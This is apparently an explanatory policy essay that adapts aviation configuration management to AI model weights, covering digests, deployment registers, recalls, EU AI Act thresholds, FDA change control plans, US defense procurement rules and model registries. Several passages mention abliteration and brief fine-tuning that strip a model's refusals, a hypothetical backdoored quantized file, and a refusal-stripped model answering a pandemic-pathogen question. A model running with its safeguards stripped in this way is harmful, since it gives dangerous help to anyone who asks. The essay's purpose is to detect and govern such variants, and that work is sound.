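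| Status accounting | A deployment register in place of a fleet list | Yes | Yes, if the supplier reports changes | Uploads and downloads, but not where copies run | None |
| Audit | A check at loading, plus behavioral tests | Yes | Attestation, inspection or outside tests | Checks of hosted files | None |

### A digest in place of a part number

Anyone can compute a digest from the file, even if the supplier provided no record, which is a big advantage over a part number.

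A digest alone, though, doesn't show which model it belongs to. A technician can look up an Airbus part number because Airbus assigned it and publishes what it stands for. Somebody has to keep a similar list that links a model's digest to its developer and to any tests of that exact version, but nobody does this for most variants.

Copies of a weight file also have no serial numbers. An airline can identify each of its aircraft, which cost millions of dollars to build. Copying a weight file costs almost nothing, and every copy has the same digest, so the digest can't show how many copies exist or which one gave a harmful answer. A hospital can get around this by numbering its servers and recording which digests each one has loaded, but a repository's operators can't because they don't know which computers its files end up on.

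The hospital also has to choose its configuration items. Separate digests for the weights, any adapter, the tokenizer, the chat template, the system prompt and the serving settings would show which of them had changed. With only one root digest for everything, a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt would look the same as a change of weights. If a supplier keeps its weights secret, the hospital can still ask for their digest, which would show when the weights changed but not what they do.

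### Approving a change to the weights

A hospital can copy the aviation process quite closely for its own servers. The program that loads models accepts only those whose digests are on an approved list, and a small board decides what goes on the list. An engineer who wants to switch to a four-bit copy proposes the change, runs an agreed set of tests, and waits for the board's decision.

The hard part is deciding how much testing a change needs. Aviation engineers can often predict a change's effect from the design. They know, for example, that new seat fabric won't alter the flight controls. A model's weights aren't divided by function as an aircraft's parts are. The same matrices help produce answers about medicine, poetry and explosives, so a small change can alter behavior widely. Abliteration or a very short round of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. The board should treat every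 change to the weights as major until tests show otherwise, even if the engineer describes it as a compressed copy of the same model.

The tests have to cover refusals as well as answer quality. Otherwise, the board could approve a model like the abliterated copy at Prime Intellect.

A hospital that buys its AI from a supplier can put similar terms in the contract. These could require the supplier to announce each change in advance, provide the new digests, and keep the old version available while the hospital tests the new one. If the supplier rents the model from another company, the same terms have to bind that company too.

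Public weights have no counterpart to the approval required for design changes to a certified airliner. An engineer can't put an altered airliner into service without that approval, because flying passengers requires certificates. Running a language model generally requires no certificate, and many open licenses expressly permit modification. A repository can refuse to host a variant, but the maker can still use it or offer it elsewhere.

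### A deployment register in place of a fleet list

A deployment register lists every model that an organization runs and when it ran. Here is an invented extract from a hospital's register, with shortened digests:

| Service | Weights | System prompt | Loaded | Removed | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment chatbot | 27fa8d13 | Version 4 | March 2 | June 9 | No. 31 |
| Appointment chatbot | e06b52c9 | Version 4 | June 9 | | No. 38 |
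| Discharge letters | 27fa8d13 | Version 11 | April 20 | | No. 34 |

If a researcher announces that the quantized file e06b52c9 contains a backdoor, the hospital can see from its records that its appointment chatbot has used that file since June 9. It can also see that the discharge letters were unaffected and that the chatbot's previous weights are still available. If it had recorded only the name of the base model, it would have to investigate both services.

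The loading program should write these entries itself, and a supplier's program could send them to customers automatically.

A repository records which files people uploaded and roughly how often others downloaded them. These records are much less useful than a fleet list, because one download can supply a thousand servers and an automated program can download the same file repeatedly. No such list exists for private copies, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one without monitoring people's computers.

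### No recall for public weights

A fleet list allows a recall like the one for A320 software in November 2025. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers could act even faster, since replacing a bad model with the previous version may take only minutes. A supplier can do the same if its contract requires it to act on a warning.

The developer of public weights can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. If Hugging Face removed a popular model's page, every downloaded copy would still work, and most people with a copy would probably never hear about the removal. Some might upload their copy to another site, as users did with the models that Civitai deleted.

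Deleting a model's page can also damage the records, because people tracing the model's descendants lose their starting point. When a site withdraws a dangerous model, it would do better to stop the downloads but keep the page, with the digests, the parent's name and the reason for withdrawal. A hospital could then still discover that it was running the withdrawn file.

### Checks at loading and behavioral tests in place of audits

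Just before a server uses a model, a program can carry out the direct counterpart of a physical configuration audit by computing the digests of the model's files and comparing them with the approved list. This is like the part-number check in an A320's cockpit, except that no technician has to remember to do it. The program should repeat the check whenever someone attaches an adapter.

Behavioral tests correspond to the functional audit and can catch an unauthorized change that the check at loading missed. Suppose the approved model refuses 98% of a set of harmful requests, and the hospital sends it 100 of them every night and investigates whenever it answers six or more. The approved model would trigger an investigation by chance on about 1.5% of nights, while a variant that refused only 90% would trigger one on about 94% of nights.

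When a model runs on a supplier's servers, the customer can ask the supplier for attestation, the right to inspect, or enough information to rerun some requests. If the supplier refuses all of these, the customer can still run statistical tests on the service's answers.

A repository holds the files uploaded to it, so it can audit them and compare each model's weights with those of the parent its maker named. Testing behavior takes more computing because the repository has to run each model, but it could start with the most popular ones. Nobody has a general right to audit a private copy. Police need legal grounds to search the computer that holds it, and they usually have those grounds only after something has gone wrong.

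### How far concentration helps

Most people get their models from very few places, so control over a few organizations would cover much of ordinary use. Hugging Face (2024) describes itself as the most widely used platform for sharing machine-learning systems. A small share of its repositories accounts for almost all downloads, and a sizable part of those downloads comes from a few groups that repackage other people's models. If the site and those groups published reliable records of each file's digest and parent model, a large share of users would have identified models without having to do anything themselves.

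Buyers such as banks, hospitals and government departments can also refuse any model without a digest and a known parent, and suppliers who want the business will provide them. Many buyers aren't asking for these yet. Maor (2026) observes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organizations are adopting open models without dealing with the risks.

These are good replies to the worry about careless use. A company that accidentally deploys an abliterated copy would probably have avoided it if the download page or the purchasing department had required the parent model to be named. They are much weaker against someone who wants the abliterated copy. That person has no customer to satisfy and can get it from any site that still offers it. The concentration could also shrink if the large sites became strict.

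### Who has to record a modification today?

Few people who modify an open model have any legal duty to record what they did. Most of the existing rules apply to the companies that develop models, sell AI products or supply governments:

| Rule | Who has to keep records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, and people whose modifications pass a compute threshold | In application, with fines possible since August 2026 |
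| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US FDA change control plans | Medical device makers that choose to use them | In use, under guidance dated August 2025 |
| US defense act for fiscal year 2026 | Defense contractors, under rules the Pentagon has to write | Enacted December 2025 |
| AI bill of materials for US defense | Defense contractors | Proposed in June 2026 |
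| US General Services Administration clause | Federal contractors and their AI suppliers | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Hugging Face's base_model field | Nobody | Optional |

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, providers must document how they built the model, keep this documentation current, and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than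 $10^{25}$ FLOP.

A person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. To see how high this is, note that training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens in the original training, and $d$ the number in the fine-tuning, the condition is

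$$6Nd>\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6ND,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d>\tfrac{1}{3}D$$

The modifier has to train on a third as much text as the original developer did. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so this would mean more than 660 billion. Here is how three ways of modifying the 7-billion-weight version compare:

| Modification | Share of the original compute | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, trained on another 500 billion tokens | 25% | No |
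| Vicuna, trained on another 370 million tokens | 0.02% | No |
| Abliteration with 300 prompts of 100 tokens | 0.0000005% | No |

This version of Llama 2 falls just short of $10^{23}$ FLOP, but the proportions would be similar for a larger model. Even CodeLlama, whose weights are unusually far from its parent's, would not reach the threshold, and abliteration falls short of it by a factor of more than 60 million.

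If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The law firm Freshfields gives this as a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Reaching the lower threshold with a model of 27 billion weights would take about 200 billion training tokens, far more than a typical hobbyist uses.

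Compute is easy to measure, which makes the rule predictable, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the guidelines' broader test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure only creates a presumption. Someone could argue that removing a powerful model's refusals meets this test by significantly changing its systemic risk. However, the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third mark, and it expects few current modifications to do so. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

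Almost no modifiers pass the threshold, but those who do have to document only the changes and the new training data. This documentation is close to what a lineage record needs, and for a small fine-tune it would often take less than an hour to write.

The rule treats the original developer differently. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a provider's own later training, including fine-tuning, always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. One "model" in the legal sense can therefore have many sets of weights, each with its own digest. An investigator who asks a developer for a model's documentation should also ask which weights it describes.

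The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### EU duties to keep logs and report incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, even if the weights are public. This works reasonably well when the provider runs the model. But if a stranger's abliterated copy causes harm on a rented server, the original developer may never find out, and the stranger probably used far less compute than the threshold that would make them a provider with a duty to report.

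The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and both the provider and the company using the system must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 73, the provider must report most serious incidents within 15 days. Until it has informed the authorities, it also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This restriction would be very useful to an investigator, because a company's natural reaction to a harmful answer is to replace the model.

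Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, however little compute the modification uses. Swapping in an abliterated model could qualify, since the test is how the change affects the system's compliance or purpose. But Article 12 doesn't specifically require the log to contain a digest of the weights, so a company could keep six months of logs without recording the exact variant.

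Companies also have more time to prepare. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Controlled updates of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a system for managing changes to AI models in medical software. A company normally needs the FDA's authorization to sell such software, and a significant change can require a new application, which would be slow for a company that wants to retrain its model every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the company describe future changes in its application and make them later without a new one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined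 Change Control Plans* (2024) calls these changes "pre-authorized".

Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumors on scans. Its plan might work like this:

1. The company states that it will retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner, and that it won't change the disease or the patients the software is for.
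2. It fixes a test in advance. The new version must find at least as many tumors as the old one on a set of scans that it never trains on, with no more false alarms, for each brand of scanner.
3. It explains what could go wrong, such as better results on new scanners at the expense of old ones, and how the test would reveal this.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. A year later, the company retrains the model. If the new version passes, the company documents the result and releases it. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

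A new version that also looked for heart disease would be outside the plan, so the company would have to check whether it needed a new application. The FDA's guidance explains when a modification still requires a new application, and what labeling and quality-control duties apply to changes within the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024, and the version on its website, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance isn't legally enforceable. The FDA has control because manufacturers need its authorization to sell the device.

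These plans show that regulators can oversee frequent changes to a model without approving each one. They also avoid the weakness of the EU's compute threshold, because whether a change is allowed depends on its purpose and test results, not on how much training it took. A hospital's change board could similarly approve all future 8-bit copies of a model in advance, provided each one passes the same medical and refusal tests as the original.

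But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw and controls. It would not cover changes made by a stranger who downloads the weights of an open medical model, fine-tunes them and shares the result. If that person sold the result as a medical device, the FDA could act against the sale, but by then other people might have copies.

### What US defense buyers require

The Pentagon has unusual leverage over its AI suppliers because it can write conditions into their contracts. In December 2025, Congress ordered several new AI policies through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The AGORA database reproduces the relevant sections.

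AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt an AI security policy that covers dangers such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks and sets standards for auditing and monitoring. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the department to write security requirements for contractors that develop, store or host AI for it, and expressly includes model weights. The requirements must be proportionate to the risk, and the department has to weigh the downside of slowing AI development. Neither section requires an inventory of model variants, although a contractor would find it hard to detect tampering without knowing which weights it was supposed to have.

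Another section, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, bars contractors from using AI "developed by" the Chinese company DeepSeek, or its successors, in their work for the department without a waiver. It doesn't mention models that other people made from DeepSeek's. If an American startup fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, renamed it and sold it to a defense contractor, the startup could argue that it developed the new model, while the department could reply that DeepSeek did most of the development. A weight fingerprint could show the contractor where the model came from, but not whether the ban covers it.

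In other cases, a fingerprint could suggest a different developer from the one the law would recognize. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model it had made by training Meta's Llama to imitate DeepSeek's R1. Comparing weights would identify the model as a descendant of Llama, but DeepSeek clearly developed it. To comply with the ban, a contractor needs to know who made each version as well as which weights it was made from.

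Section 1533 set up a team to assess AI models across the department. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* reports that the team's guidelines are to require documentation of how developers made a model. Lawfare doubts that the team's framework will give much attention to safety in practice.

The department has had trouble keeping track of its AI for years. GAO (2022) recommended that it draw up a plan or roadmap for its inventory of AI activities. Even a complete inventory wouldn't replace a deployment register, because it can list a project without recording which weights the project uses.

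### The proposed bill of materials

The closest that Congress has come to configuration management for models is a proposed amendment to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Bynum (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would stop the department from signing or renewing a contract that uses AI unless the supplier provides a machine-readable bill of materials. For every model, including fine-tuned ones, it would have to give:

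- the name, version, supplier, origin and lineage
- an "integrity reference", presumably a digest or something similar
- the settings and safety filters used in production
- a history of who changed each component, when and why
- the process for approving changes

The supplier would have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. If someone found a backdoor in a popular quantized model, the department could ask every AI contractor whether it used that file and have the answers within two days.

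The amendment would cover identification, change management and status accounting well. Audit is the main gap, because the amendment doesn't require anyone to compare the bill of materials with what the server has loaded. A supplier could keep accurate documents for the approved model and run another one by mistake, just as airlines mistakenly installed spare computers with the wrong software. Requiring a digest check when the server loads a model would fix much of this problem.

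Contractors might object to the amount of detail. The amendment's list also includes every software dependency, the license and country of origin of each dataset, and the computing hardware. A small company that uses a commercial chatbot to draft reports for the Pentagon might be unable to get most of this from the chatbot's developer. The lineage and digest fields would be far easier to provide than the full list, and would be enough to answer the most urgent questions.

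The consulting firm ML Strategies reported that a House committee had already added an AI software bill of materials to its version of the previous year's NDAA. The House passed its 2027 bill 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On October 6, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the two chambers as still reconciling their versions. The bill of materials will bind contractors only if the final law includes it.

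The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, is drafting its own contract clause. The March 2026 draft would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026) and included requirements for change management (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). The substantially revised version GSA published in June focuses on protecting government data that large language models process. It would give contractors 72 hours to report an incident, according to PubKGroup.

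*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the revised clause's requirements would pass down the supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that have no contract with the government. This is the most useful part of the clause for tracking variants, because a requirement to report digests could be passed down the same way. That would help with hidden resellers, which make some requests hard to trace. The clause was still a proposal when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it on July 20.

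### Should governments register modified models?

The first calls for a public register of AI models focused on the largest models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that the public couldn't see who might be responsible for the technology's benefits and risks. A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues) proposed national databases in which developers would have to enter their most advanced models before releasing them. Governments would enforce this mainly by restricting other companies' use of unregistered models, so a developer that didn't register would lose customers.

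Extending the idea to modified models would have advantages. A hospital could look up a file's digest to find the model's maker and parent. Researchers who found a flaw in a base model could notify the makers of its registered descendants. Investigators who seized a variant could check the registered candidates first. An unregistered model on a commercial server would be suspicious, whereas today a missing record is normal.

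The most obvious objection is the workload. People add about 2,500 repositories to Hugging Face every day. If officials spent an hour on each, more than 300 of them would have to work seven days a week to keep up. An automatic register would avoid most of that work, but it would accept false entries as easily as true ones.

Privacy is a harder problem, because many variants never leave the organization that made them. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its clients' files, and a register that described the training data could reveal who those clients were. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, identified one benefit of open models as letting people use them without sharing data with anyone else. Compulsory registration of private copies would reduce that benefit.

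The registration rule would also be a heavy burden on research. Falk and colleagues' experiments on reconstructing family trees used collections of 130 related models, and a single training run can save dozens of versions. If every model and saved version needed its own entry, researchers would spend a lot of time registering files that nobody else would run. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusals from 13 models to find out how refusal works, and students or small laboratories might avoid such work if it put their names on a government list of dangerous models. Large companies have lawyers to handle the paperwork, so the rule could shift research toward them.

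A register of model variants is unlikely to catch the people who matter most, since a person planning an attack won't register theirs. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* describes a similar and common argument against safety reviews of open models, that criminals will use a different version with the safeguards removed. In the article's example, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked such a version of a Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. The article nonetheless favors reviewing open models. A register could still help an investigation after an attack if it included the published variant that the attacker downloaded.

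*AI Model Registries* recognizes the need to protect confidential and hazardous information, and concludes that governments can get basic insight without undue burden. That seems plausible for a few dozen frontier models from large companies, but much less so for more than three million repositories, many of them from hobbyists.

A narrower register would keep most of the benefits. Companies whose public models have more than a certain number of users could record the digests of what they serve, and large hosting sites could record the digests and parents of their most-downloaded files. This would cover about 45,000 repositories instead of three million, and software could create most of the entries. Private experiments and home use would be exempt. The register would miss many deliberate misusers, but a compulsory register of every variant would probably miss them too, and it would burden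 everyone else much more.
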